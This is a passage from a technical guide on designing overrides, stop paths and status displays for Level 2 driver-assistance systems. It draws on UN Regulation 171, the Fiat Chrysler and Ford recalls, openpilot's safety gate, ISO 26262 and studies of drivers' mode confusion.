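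A single torque threshold forces the designer to trade one error against the other, so it is better to reduce the support gradually. If T is the driver's torque and T₀ the torque at which lane centring should have no influence left, the software can multiply its own steering torque by (1 − T/T₀). With T₀ at 5 N·m, a driver who applies 1 N·m feels the support drop by a fifth, and at 4 N·m only a fifth of it is left. At 5 N·m the support reaches zero without a sudden release. T₀ can also be well below the legal ceiling, because a resting arm weakens the support for a while without cancelling it.

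The duration of the torque also helps to distinguish a deliberate override from an accidental one. A rut produces a brief spike, while a driver who wants to change course keeps pushing. But at 120 km/h the car covers ten metres in 0.3 seconds, so the software should start to yield at once and use the extra time only to decide whether the driver is making a small correction or ending lane centring. Sensors in the rim that detect a hand help with that decision. Torque without a hand on the wheel is probably from a knee or the road, so it should not end lane centring and leave nobody steering.

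How the manufacturer measures the force matters too. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2021 proposal for the older steering rules, UN Regulation 79, that would let testers take the overriding torque either from the car's internal sensor or from an external device such as a steering robot. The two readings can differ because the internal sensor sits further down the steering column, so in a quick movement some of the driver's effort goes into accelerating the wheel and never reaches the sensor. A designer who tunes the threshold on the internal signal should use a robot to check how much torque the driver must apply at the wheel, especially in a fast swerve.

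Comfort has some effect on safety, because drivers stop using systems they dislike. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) includes a European survey with almost 13,500 responses about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. It links three factors (the systems' precision, perceived security and stress reduction) to satisfaction, trust and ultimately use. Lane keeping that resists the driver's steering, or disengages whenever an arm rests on the wheel, would probably do poorly on all three factors.

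### What steering should do to the speed

The regulation requires the driver's steering input to override lane centring. This rule doesn't cover speed control, so carmakers can choose between several designs.

The simplest design is for steering to cancel everything. The driver then controls the whole car and doesn't have to remember which functions are still on. But a driver who steers hard is quite likely avoiding something in the way, which is a bad time to lose the early, gentle braking that adaptive cruise control provides. In an electric car, cancelling speed control can also trigger strong regenerative braking (the motor slows the car and recharges the battery), which the driver may mistake for a fault.

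If steering cancels only lane centring, adaptive cruise control still manages the car's speed and its distance from the traffic ahead. For years, turning the wheel in a Tesla ended Autosteer but left cruise control running, whereas pressing the brake ended both. In SAE's terms, the car has dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, and the driver may not notice. Suppose she is following a lorry at 80 km/h, with the speed set to 120, and steers onto a slip road. The radar no longer detects the lorry, so the car accelerates at, say, 1.5 m/s². Three seconds later it is approaching a tight bend at 96 km/h, and the driver believes she took over when she turned the wheel.

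A rule bars the off button from automatically switching the car to plain cruise control, but no such rule covers a steering override. The two ways of taking over can therefore leave the same car in different states, which is likely to cause mode confusion.

Under a third design, the driver and the system share the steering. UNECE permits this for minor corrections, giving a pothole as its example, and the gradual scheme described above is one way to build it. The driver can move away from a lorry within her lane, or take a bend a little wider, without losing the support. She also has a reason to keep her hands on the wheel, since holding it doesn't switch anything off. But she can misjudge how much of the steering she is doing. In a long bend, with light pressure on the wheel, she may think she is steering while the motor supplies most of the torque, and find out otherwise when the support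 ends.

General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise has used a variant with clearer boundaries. When the driver steers, the system pauses its own steering and shows a blue light on the wheel. It resumes steering and turns the light green once she has brought the car back to the middle of the lane, so she doesn't have to press a button after every swerve around debris. But the wheel can start to move under her hands after she has kept the car centered for a few seconds, so the design depends heavily on her seeing the light.

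Sharing is the best choice for small corrections. For anything larger, lane centring should end and wait for the driver's confirmation, while speed control keeps the gap but does not accelerate. This solves the slip-road problem, because the car would stay at 80 km/h after the lorry had gone. It also matches the compromise proposed for the brake, so the driver only has to learn that after she intervenes, the car may slow down for others but will not speed up until she tells it to. Paragraph 5.5.3 has no specific rule on when steering support may return after an override, so a manufacturer has to do better than the minimum here.

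### Refusing a manoeuvre

Cars that start lane changes by themselves also need a control for rejecting a manoeuvre. Under the first series of amendments, the driver must have enough time to reject an announced manoeuvre, by an easily accessible means, or to take back unassisted control. If the driver rejects it, the system may not start the same manoeuvre again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent. Without this restriction, a car stuck behind a lorry could propose the same lane change every few seconds until the driver gave in or missed a proposal.

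UNECE asks for at least three seconds' notice where possible. At 120 km/h the car travels 100 metres in that time, while the driver has to notice the announcement, check her mirror and find the control. The indicator stalk is a natural choice for this control because she already uses it for lane changes and can reach it without looking. Pushing the stalk against the announced direction would reject the manoeuvre.

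Once a lane change has begun, the driver's steering ends it unless she is supporting the planned movement or making a minor correction. The software can compare the direction of her torque with the planned path. During a change to the left, for example, pushing left is support and pushing right is an override. A frightened driver who holds the wheel straight is harder to classify, because she is resisting the whole movement but may apply so little torque that it would count as a small correction in normal lane keeping. Steady resistance during a lane change should therefore count as an override at a lower torque than usual. The system then has to bring the car back into one clear lane without pulling against her.

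### Buttons, stalks and screens

The off switch lets the driver end all the assistance without braking, accelerating or swerving. UNECE requires the system's controls to be clearly identified and distinguishable, for example by size, shape, colour or spacing, but allows a control to have several functions. Paragraph 5.5.3 does not require a physical button.

The off switch should probably be a physical button or stalk, because the driver can find it by touch. To use a flat screen she has to look at it, and at 120 km/h the car travels 67 metres during a two-second glance. Under the regulation, the dashboard and instrument panel do not count as places a driver needs to look at for driving, and after she has looked away for five seconds the system must prompt her to look back at the road. By that measure, a driver searching a dashboard menu for the off switch would count as inattentive.

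Many cars mix the two. Aston Martin's *Drive Assistance Systems* describes separate controls for cancelling and resuming the set speed, alongside a menu where the driver chooses full, custom or no assistance and must confirm any deactivation. Asking for confirmation is reasonable for protective functions. Euro NCAP's draft likewise requires that a driver not be able to switch off a default-on function with a single button push, and that the function come back on at the next start.

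A Level 2 system is off by default, so the driver should have to turn it on deliberately but be able to turn it off with one press and no confirmation prompt. Emergency braking should be harder to turn off. If a designer puts both kinds of function in one menu, either emergency braking will be too easy to turn off, or the driver will have to answer "Are you sure?" while the car is steering towards a barrier.

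The button that stops the system should have no other function. If the same button switches the system off and on, a frightened driver who presses it twice will switch the system back on. Separate cancel and resume controls prevent this if they are far enough apart and feel different under a thumb. Buttons on the steering wheel are easy to reach on a motorway, where the wheel hardly turns. In a tight bend they move away from where the driver expects them, while a stalk on the steering column stays in place.

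People under stress often fail to use even a good button, like the one beside the escalator in Somerville, and drivers rarely practise using theirs. The first series of amendments makes a modest attempt to address this for systems that start manoeuvres themselves. At least once a month, while the car is stationary, the driver has to confirm that she has read and understood the information material, which must explain how to override the system. If the car can tell its users apart, the interval can be up to three months. Confirming a text on a screen is weak training. The car could instead ask her to press the real cancel button, which takes no longer and would at least give her monthly practice in reaching for it.

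## Build a stop path that survives faults in the AI, computer and network

When the driver presses the cancel button or the brake pedal, the command has to pass through switches, wiring, software and actuators before the car responds. Together, these form the stop path. The main design rule is that a stop must not depend on the component it stops. If the computer that requests engine torque also has to process the cancel command, the driver cannot cancel the request once that computer hangs.

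The rule is hard to apply because a car's systems share many components. The same wiring often carries both the torque request and the command to end it, and one battery may power every computer involved.

### From the brake pedal to the wheels

A press on the brake pedal does two separate things. It pushes fluid towards the brakes, with a booster multiplying the force of the driver's foot, and it sends an electrical signal that the driver is braking. The fluid slows the car, but only the signal cancels the assistance. In a typical design the signal travels as follows:

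1. A switch or sensor at the pedal registers the movement.
2. A small computer reads the switch and puts a message on the CAN bus, the shared wiring through which the car's computers talk to each other.
3. The driver-assistance computer reads the message and stops requesting torque.
4. The engine computer receives the new request, or notices that requests have ceased, and reduces its output.

The signal can get lost at each step, and the brakes themselves can fail too.

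| Place | How the stop gets lost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal switch | A stuck contact reads "not pressed" | Two contacts that work in opposite directions, so that a fault makes them disagree |
| Computer that reads the switch | It hangs and repeats an old value | A counter that must change with every message |
| CAN bus | A short circuit silences every message | Receivers treat silence as a reason to stop |
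| Driver-assistance computer | It crashes or ignores the message | A separate device that can block its commands |
| Engine or steering computer | It goes on obeying the last request | Requests expire unless the sender renews them |
| Brake booster | The pedal needs much more force | A mechanical link from the pedal, and a second brake |

A faulty neural network doesn't break any of these links. If it mistakes a crack in the road for a lane marking, its steering commands still arrive on time and in the correct format, so checks for missing or old data don't catch the mistake. Protection has to come from a driver who intervenes and from limits on how hard the system may steer, accelerate or brake.

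### A cruise control that drivers could not cancel

In 2018 FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, recalled 4,815,661 vehicles because, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-332* (2018), the engine computer did not cancel a torque request from the cruise control if the main CAN bus failed. If the bus failed while the car was below its set speed and the cruise control was requesting torque, the request could lock, and the car would hold its speed or accelerate.

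NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warned in a 2018 letter, *Cruise Control cannot be Cancelled*, that drivers might be unable to turn off cruise control with either the brake pedal or the off switch. Presumably both cancel signals had to reach the engine computer over the bus that had just failed.

The brake pedal still worked, and the brakes could overpower the engine. Suppose the stuck request accelerates the car at 1.5 m/s² and the brakes alone could slow it at 8 m/s². The car then slows at 6.5 m/s² and needs about 85 metres to stop from 120 km/h, 16 metres more than usual. If the driver first spends five seconds pressing the cancel button, the car gains another 27 km/h before she starts to brake.

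NHTSA told owners to brake firmly and steadily, shift to neutral, and select park once the car had stopped. Steady braking matters because many petrol engines supply the vacuum for the brake booster but produce little of it under heavy load, so a driver who pumps the pedal can use up the assistance. Shifting to neutral disconnected the engine from the wheels but did not necessarily cancel cruise control. In its chronology of the case, FCA US (2018) noted that some models cancelled cruise control in neutral or park only after the engine had revved up to a certain speed.

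Dodge Journeys built before the 2014 model year did not have the defect. The company introduced it by changing how the software handled the fault. The repair was also a software change, which makes the engine computer clear any active torque request if the bus stops communicating.

Engineers found the defect in October 2017, when they disabled the whole data bus while following a newly upgraded test procedure. No earlier test was known to have shown it. The only suspected case on the road was a rented Dodge Journey, which the company bought and took apart. Inside a front wing it found dead rodents, a nest and damaged wiring, but a short circuit in those wires could not have disabled the bus. Some of the car's computers had stored fault codes for lost communication, and by late May 2018 nobody had explained them.

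FCA US's *Statement* (2018) put the affected vehicles' total distance at more than 200 billion miles, with no known crash or injury from the defect. This record mostly reflects that the data bus very rarely failed at the wrong moment. It is poor evidence that drivers would cope with the fault, since hardly any of them had to, so it doesn't show that the recall was excessive.

By the end of 2019, about a year and a half after the first notices, dealers had dealt with the defect in 3,629,629 vehicles, or 75 per cent, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 18V-332* (2020). Excluding those scrapped, stolen or exported, more than a million vehicles were still outstanding.

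### What should happen when messages stop

The engine computer should have applied a short time-out to each torque request, so that the request expired unless the cruise control renewed it. A time-out works even when the bus has failed, because it doesn't depend on a cancel message getting through.

When the time runs out, the default should be no request for engine torque. The driver should have a second route to the engine computer that bypasses the bus, such as a wire straight from the brake switch. This route should have its own contact in the switch and its own input at the engine computer, because two signals that pass through one connector can be lost together.

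Engineers use a related device, the watchdog timer, to detect when a program has stopped. The program has to send regular signals, and the watchdog acts if one doesn't arrive. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), a book on tolerating software faults, raises the question of what to do if the watchdog itself fails.

*AVD* (2026) describes a remotely driven wheelchair whose motors are meant to run only while a safety controller holds an "enable" signal on. If the controller loses power, it releases the motors. But it can also crash with the signal stuck on, which *AVD* lists as an open gap in the design. A common remedy is to require a signal that keeps switching on and off, since a frozen controller produces a constant one.

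A local time-out near the actuators can respond to a fault faster than a central watchdog because it doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an automated vehicle in which a central watchdog collects status reports from all the software modules and passes a summary to the program that chooses the response. When the driver software for the satellite receiver and motion sensor crashed, the car could no longer locate itself, and the modules stopped sending driving commands. The response came late, partly because the watchdog had to assemble the reports first. The vehicle also has a gate close to the actuators that enters an emergency mode by itself if commands stop arriving.

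*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle whose central computer and separate drive modules both use time-outs. The central computer stops all the modules if it loses contact with any of them, and a module stops itself if it loses contact with the central computer. An independent safety system can also remove the drive torque, and people can trigger it with a switch on the vehicle or a wireless emergency stop. The Fiat Chrysler design needed a second layer like this for the engine.

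Removing torque is a good default for an engine but a poor one for lane centring in a bend. In the earlier example of a 600-metre bend at 120 km/h, a car that suddenly loses all steering support reaches the edge of its lane in just under one second. Suppose the steering motor's own computer instead fades out the last valid command evenly over two seconds. The missing sideways acceleration grows from zero to 1.9 m/s², so after t seconds the car has drifted

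1.9 × t³ / 12 metres.

It uses up its 0.85 metres after about 1.75 seconds, which gives the driver almost twice as long. The fade has to run inside the steering motor's computer, because the fault may have cut off everything else.

Fading out from the last command is right only if that command was good, which it probably was if messages just stop. If the steering computer receives a command beyond its limits, it should reject that command and fade out from the last acceptable one.

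### How long the stop may take

At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres every second, so it travels 3.3 metres during a 100-millisecond time-out. The time-out is only part of the delay. The table breaks down the total delay in removing torque for two cases, using illustrative figures that a designer would replace with worst-case measurements from the actual car.

| Stage | Driver brakes, bus works | Bus fails |
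|---|---|---|
| Pedal switch and signal filtering | 20 ms | none |
| Wait for the next message, or for the time-out | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Receiving computer acts | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Torque falls away | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 150 ms | 210 ms |
| Distance at 120 km/h | 5.0 m | 7.0 m |

The car would have covered those metres anyway, so only the function's effect on the car during that time matters. For cruise control the effect is tiny, since an engine that accelerates the car at 1.5 m/s² for 210 milliseconds adds about 1 km/h.

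Steering leaves much less room. Suppose the bus fails during a hard correction, and the motor keeps producing a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² until the time-out takes effect. After 210 milliseconds the car has moved less than 7 centimetres to the side, but it is drifting at 0.63 metres per second. If the driver needs another second to correct this, the car ends up 0.70 metres off its line, just inside the 0.85 metres available. With a time-out of 500 milliseconds, the car would reach the edge of the lane about 0.8 seconds after the fault, probably before the driver had responded.

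*AVD* specifies such a time-out for the wheelchair, which goes to neutral 500 milliseconds after it loses its remote driver and brakes after 1,500. In half a second, the wheelchair travels 0.8 metres at a brisk walking pace of 6 km/h, which is tolerable. A car on a motorway travels nearly 17 metres in that time, so a time-out designed for a slower machine can be much too long for a car.

A time-out can also be too short, because networks occasionally lose a message. Suppose the sender transmits every 20 milliseconds and one message in a thousand is lost at random. A 40-millisecond time-out would expire after two losses in a row, about once every five and a half hours of driving. A 60-millisecond time-out would expire after three in a row, less than once every 5,000 hours. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when a large motor starts, so both time-outs would expire more often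 than this. With a 100-millisecond time-out, the function keeps running through four lost messages in a row and the car still stays in its lane in the example above, so 100 milliseconds is a reasonable starting point for steering.

The receiver also has to check that each message is new. A computer can crash while its network chip keeps sending the last value, and a time-out alone won't catch this because messages keep arriving. *AVD* therefore combines its time-out with a sequence number, so the safety controller can detect an old command even if it arrives on time.

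### openpilot's gate between the AI and the car

The American company comma.ai publishes the code of its driver-assistance system, openpilot, so anyone can examine the system's stop path. Openpilot provides adaptive cruise control and lane centring on cars that already have electronically controlled steering, brakes and accelerator. A neural network on an add-on computer interprets the road. The computer's commands reach the car through the panda, a separate microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) that can block them.

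The panda runs safety rules written for each type of car, which comma.ai keeps in a companion project, *opendbc*. According to the *opendbc* documentation, the panda starts in a silent mode in which it sends nothing to the car. Software has to select a safety mode before any command can pass. One mode lets everything through, but comma.ai disables it in released versions.

In a normal safety mode, the panda lets control messages onto the CAN bus only while its variable "controls_allowed" is true. Otherwise it blocks them, whatever the main computer sends. The comma.ai blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that switching on cruise control sets the variable and cancelling cruise control clears it. The brake pedal must always clear it immediately.

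The stop therefore does not depend on the main computer. Pressing the brake still closes the gate if the neural network is wrong or the program running it crashes in the middle of a turn. The rules are also short enough for people to review and test exhaustively, which nobody can do with the neural network.

The gate also limits commands while it is open. The current documentation, *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately with the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For steering, comma.ai sets the limit so that the car takes 0.9 seconds at maximum actuation to move one metre sideways.

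At constant sideways acceleration, the limit of one metre in 0.9 seconds corresponds to about 2.5 m/s². A car with 0.85 metres to spare would reach the edge of its lane after 0.83 seconds. A driver with her hands on the wheel has a fair chance of correcting the error in that time, because she feels it begin. A driver who needs a full second to react has very little chance, because the car would already be 1.2 metres off its line.

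A command can also be wrong while staying within every limit. The panda cannot distinguish a slow drift towards a barrier from ordinary lane centring. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that unexpected steering may occur, and that the system may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers. The driver has to notice such an error, and the gate only ensures that her intervention takes effect.

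In the bend, a gate that closes when the driver brakes also removes the steering support, which contradicts the blog post's stronger claim that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". Blocking is the right response to a runaway command, but a car that permits hands-free driving also needs the steering motor to fade out its support after the gate closes.

comma.ai also writes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. For the gate and the actuator limits this is fair. But the first principle in the same post is that the driver must always pay attention, and the camera-based software that checks her attention runs outside the panda. If it fails, the gate still works, but perhaps nobody is ready to use it.

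The gate also depends on the car. The panda needs a signal that the driver is braking, and if that signal comes over the CAN bus, it can disappear, as it did in the Fiat Chrysler vehicles. A gate must therefore close when the brake message is missing. The gate also relies on the steering motor staying within its own limits. comma.ai uses only the messages that the manufacturer intended for driver assistance, so it benefits from the protections already built into the car.

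Finally, anyone can change published code. The company asks people who modify openpilot not to weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. Anyone who alters the safety rules must keep the full set of tests passing and may not use the openpilot name. The company bans violators from its servers, but they could still drive with a weakened gate. A manufacturer can better guard against this by using a chip that runs only software with the manufacturer's digital signature.

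### Integrity levels and independence

comma.ai says that it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard. That is a weaker claim than certification, and the company offers no warranty of fitness for any purpose. The standard is still the best guide to how much care each part of a stop path needs.

ISO 26262 combines ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary good engineering is enough. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that the level determines how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be.

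The rating of a stop function depends heavily on controllability, which is how likely drivers are to avoid harm if the function fails. For a hazard that could kill and that arises in everyday driving, the standard assigns level D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, C if between 90 and 99 per cent could, and B if at least 99 per cent could. A cruise control that won't cancel might get a B, because nearly everyone can press the brake. But the designer may count on the brakes only if they still work after the same fault. In a car whose brake pedal acts purely through electronics, a fault that disabled the cancel signal might also disable the brakes, and the rating would then have to go up.

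NHTSA (2018) applied the early stages of the standard to a generic lane-centring system and derived five safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements, so even this single function needs far more than a reliable off switch.

The standard lets designers split a demanding requirement between two redundant parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. A level D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM, as long as the two parts are sufficiently independent. Decomposition is attractive for AI because nobody knows how to verify a large neural network to level D.

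*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for a level D function with a simpler monitor, verified to level B for example, and a verified way of reaching a safe state. The idea is sound, but if the monitor has only level B, the AI component must also reach level B, which is the difficulty the split was supposed to remove. If the designer can claim only QM for the AI component, the monitor and everything it needs to stop the function must meet level D. Assuming QM is safer for a stop path, and it is practical because a gate contains so little code.

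A system can also compare the outputs of several networks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes three redundant channels trained on independent datasets, with a voter that acts when any two agree. Independent training should reduce the errors the channels share, although low sun or worn lane markings can still cause all three to fail. Voting improves the driving, but the stop should not wait for it. A definite press of the brake has to end speed control even if all three networks classify the road as empty.

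Physical parts also fail at random, and the standard sets targets for how often. For level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. If 4.8 million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that still allows about 14 failures a year. A second route can make up for these failures if it works when the first one fails. If the second route breaks on average once in a million hours and nobody ever checks it, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it has failed after 5,000 hours of driving. If the car checks it at every start, the chance that it fails during a one-hour trip is about one in a million.

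Two parts can also fail together because one disturbs the other. The ISO 26262 term for the absence of such knock-on failures is "freedom from interference". On a shared chip, the AI software could overwrite the stop software's memory or take up all the processor's time. Hardware can protect that memory and reserve processor time for the stop software. A separate microcontroller like the panda avoids both problems, but a faulty computer can still flood a shared bus with messages and delay the brake signal.

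Two parts can be free from interference, meaning they never disturb each other, and still not be independent. They may lose power through the same fuse, or contain the same mistake because one team wrote both. A designer should therefore trace each part back to its power supply, connectors and programmers, and look for anything the two share.

### When the brakes are the part that fails

Drivers of the Fiat Chrysler vehicles could fall back on the brakes. But brakes can also fail because of their electronics, as two Ford recalls in 2025 show. Both involved the electronic brake booster, which has a motor and its own computer.

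Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025), filed with NHTSA that December, covers 679 vehicles. Ford expected about one per cent of them to have the defect, which could make the brake booster wrongly enter its fail-safe mode while the vehicle was moving, including when a driver-assistance function was in use. The front brakes then received hydraulic pressure without any boost, and the electric parking brakes came on to help at the rear wheels.

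Ford traced the fault to a mismatch between resistors inside a chip. The mismatch was within the specification, but at certain motor speeds it could make the module register an error. No earlier test had revealed this. Ford knew of three warranty claims and no crashes, and decided to replace the boosters.

The larger recall came in July and affected 312,120 vehicles. According to Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), a brief dip and recovery in the supply voltage could cause a current surge. A monitor then flagged the current as excessive and shut down the motor. Ford counted 37 warranty claims and one alleged low-speed crash, with no injuries.

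In both cases a safety mechanism caused the loss of boost. Shutting down protects the booster's motor and electronics but makes a moving car less safe. If losing the boost halves the braking from 8 to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 120 km/h doubles from 69 to 139 metres. The fault also latched, so the boost stayed off until the driver had switched off the car and the module had gone through a sleep cycle, even though the voltage dip behind the larger recall lasted only a moment. A module that tries again once the current is back to normal would be better for the driver, and Ford's software update keeps the boost available through such disturbances.

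Ford's repairs went faster than Fiat Chrysler's because Ford could send that update over the air. By the second quarter of 2026, Ford's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026) counted 287,314 vehicles as remedied, or 92 per cent in less than a year. Remote updates are an advantage for a stop path, but they can also spread a mistake quickly, and the Fiat Chrysler defect also began with a software change.

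Losing brake boost has an extra consequence during assisted driving, because unboosted pressure at the front wheels has to come from the driver's foot, which is usually off the pedal. If the boost fails while adaptive cruise control is slowing the car towards a queue, the front brakes may do little until the driver reacts, unless another pump can build up the pressure. Ford's vehicles alert the driver with warning lights, messages and a sound, but when she brakes, the pedal travels further and feels different than usual.

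The driver-assistance computer should also respond to the loss of brake boost. It should stop accelerating at once, tell the driver to brake hard, and use any braking still available, such as engine braking or an electric car's motor. Lane centring should continue, because a driver pushing an unfamiliar pedal with all her strength should not also have to take over the steering.

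## Show the driver whether the function is active

A driver will only stop a function if she knows it is running, and she will only steer if she knows the car isn't steering for her. She needs to see at a glance whether the system is off, in stand-by or active, and whether it controls the speed, the steering or both. She also needs to know whether the system is close to a boundary and, if so, what she has to do.

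If the driver is wrong about whether the function is active, she may have little time to find out. Suppose lane centring ends on a straight motorway while the car is pointing half a degree off the lane's direction. At 120 km/h, the car drifts sideways at 0.29 metres per second and uses up its 0.85 metres of spare room in about three seconds. In the 600-metre bend, this takes less than one second. She has slightly longer if speed control ends, since a car doing 120 km/h closes a 60-metre gap to traffic moving at 80 km/h in 5.4 seconds.

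### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Most of the display rules are in paragraphs 5.5.2 and 5.5.4.1 of the regulation. UNECE requires signals to be unambiguous and timely, and the whole interface must not cause mode confusion with the car's other systems. The table pairs the more specific rules with the mistakes they can prevent.

| Rule | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Show whether the system is in stand-by or active | The driver presses the button, sees a symbol and lets go of the wheel, although the system is only waiting |
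| Report a boundary ahead and a boundary reached | She expects the system to cope with roadworks |
| Indicate any specific action she must take | She hears a chime and looks for its cause when she should be steering |
| Rank simultaneous signals by urgency | A speed-limit notice hides a request to take the wheel |
| Show which features remain after a partial failure | She assumes the car is steering when it only controls the speed |
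| Make the status display distinguishable from that of an automated driving system | She takes Level 2 for Level 3 and stops watching the road |
| Do not switch to another continuous function when she turns the system off | She believes she has full control while cruise control holds the speed |

The last rule matters because a driver who presses the off button expects the car to slow down once her foot is off the accelerator. If plain cruise control took over from adaptive cruise control, the car would hold its speed towards a queue of traffic instead of braking for it.

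The rules don't require the system to show when it is off, so a manufacturer may indicate that state by showing nothing. That keeps the panel uncluttered, but the driver can't tell whether the system is off or its symbol has failed.

A visual signal alone can be enough for most changes. UNECE requires the system to notify the driver immediately when it exceeds a boundary, but lets the manufacturer choose between visual, audible and haptic (touch) signals to suit the circumstances. In cars, a sound or vibration at a boundary is compulsory only when nobody is steering and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking. By then the car has no spare room left, so a designer should add the sound earlier, as soon as the steering support starts to fade.

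A correct display can still mislead the driver, because "active" means only that the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries". A manufacturer may declare boundaries that the system cannot detect, if it can justify to the approval authority why this does not make the system unsafe. The symbol may therefore stay green while the car follows an old lane marking into a barrier. *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a method for assessing how drivers take over, notes that drivers of Level 2 cars have to detect such situations themselves, and that some systems also switch off suddenly without warning.

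Researchers call these silent failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes an experiment with 48 participants on interfaces that help drivers anticipate such failures. The participants were 23 to 42 years old, with an average age of 27.5, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with older drivers before relying on the results.

Consumer tests give manufacturers a reason to do more than the minimum. Tough, Grover and Avery explain in *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology* that Euro NCAP awards points for a continuous status display and for signals when the level of assistance changes. These points count towards a driver engagement score, which caps the score a car can get for its assistance, so a car that steers very well still gains little if it doesn't keep the driver informed.

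The scheme is less strict about blocked sensors. To score highly, the car has to deactivate the affected function within two minutes of the blockage and show a warning within five. A car could meet both limits by deactivating the function after two minutes and warning the driver three minutes later. At 120 km/h, it would travel six kilometres in between. The regulation's duty to report a detected failure should prevent this in an approved Level 2 car, but a designer shouldn't treat five minutes as a target.

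### How drivers get the mode wrong

Mode confusion, in which users lose track of the active mode, is older than driver assistance. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) mentions research on it in text editors from the 1980s. Drivers can also be unsure what their car is equipped with. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drivers misjudge their car's automation, and that some of the uncertainty is about whether the car has a function at all.

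The most detailed recent observations come from *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), a study in Gothenburg in which 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a public road for about 45 minutes. The drivers could use a Level 2 system throughout. On some stretches they could also use what seemed to be a Level 3 system, but a person hidden in the back seat was driving.

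Three participants accidentally ended the Level 2 assistance a total of six times by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They took a while to notice, and they didn't know why it had ended. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Some repeated the mistake. A message such as "Assistance off: brake pressed" would have told them what to avoid, and Kim and colleagues also suggest that the display explain repeated errors.

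Five of the 16 participants took their hands off the wheel a total of 11 times while using Level 2, although the researchers had told them to keep holding it. In two cases their hands hovered near the rim, as if they were testing the system, but in the other nine they may have thought they were in Level 3. Three participants made the opposite mistake and held the wheel during Level 3, which is harmless in itself but suggests that the two modes looked much alike to them.

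Three drivers were also unsure of the mode after the car first asked them to take over from Level 3. Two of them expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using earlier, but it switched to manual driving. There are reasons to switch to manual driving rather than restore the earlier mode. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers preferred to go from Level 3 to manual driving, and a car that always ends up in the same mode is easier to learn.

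Drivers in the study tried to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available 16 times with one display and three times with the other. Kim and colleagues attribute this to trial and error and doubt that the display was the cause. With 16 participants, the difference could be chance. But the participants used the displays in different orders, so learning alone does not easily explain such a large difference. A manufacturer who got this result should test the two displays again.

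*Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020) observed 21 drivers of a Level 2 car on a public highway. According to Kim and colleagues' account of the study, drivers often learnt from the car's speed, not the display, that cruise control had started or ended. They realised they were driving manually when the car didn't slow down as they expected. Drivers also missed an unintended deactivation, even though the car signalled it both visually and with a sound.

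In these studies, small groups drove unfamiliar cars, so the counts are a poor guide to how often experienced owners make such mistakes. In the 2020 study, the accidental deactivations happened early in the drives, which suggests that people learn. But every new owner still has to learn, and someone who picks up a hire car at an airport may be on the motorway ten minutes later.

Drivers probably make more mode errors when one car has several levels of automation. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which people who alternated between partial and conditional automation (Levels 2 and 3) made more of these errors than people who had only partial automation. This is good support for the rule that the two status displays must be clearly different, and it suggests that a different shade of the same symbol is not enough.

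### Symbols, colours and words

Car makers have no standard colour for showing that a function is active. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, collected 23 Level 2 displays from 20 brands and found that they typically marked an active function in green, blue, white, or green and white. A driver who has learnt that blue means active could misread Super Cruise, where a blue light on the wheel has meant that the steering is paused.

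Lane keeping has two common symbols, a steering wheel with hands on it and one without. The symbol without hands is meant to show that the car is helping to steer, but a driver may well read it as permission to let go.

To find out which graphics help, Kim and colleagues produced 45 still images. They combined three ways of drawing the gap to the car ahead, five ways of drawing the lane or the steering wheel, and three treatments of the requirement to hold the wheel. Each of 1,080 people who had used Level 2 saw one image online and answered questions about who was controlling the speed and steering, and whether the driver had to keep their hands on the wheel.

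The drawings of the gap and the lane had no significant effect, and people's answers about who was in control varied widely. The notice about holding the wheel did make a difference:

| Notice in the image | Correct answers about holding the wheel |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Icon of hands on a wheel | 87.8% |
| The same icon with "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |

The icon with text cut the share of wrong or unsure answers from 17.5 to 5.6 per cent. About 360 people saw each version, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

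The other result does not show that status graphics are useless. Every image contained the same two standard symbols for cruise control and lane keeping, so the experiment compared different additions to an existing status display. Both functions were also active in every image, so participants never had to distinguish active from stand-by, which is the harder task on the road.

The figure of 82.5 per cent, on the other hand, is probably higher than it would be on the road. The introduction to the questionnaire had just told all participants that they still had to keep their hands on the wheel, and drivers on a motorway do not get that reminder just before they need it. Even with the reminder, more than one in six of those who saw no notice got the answer wrong or didn't know.

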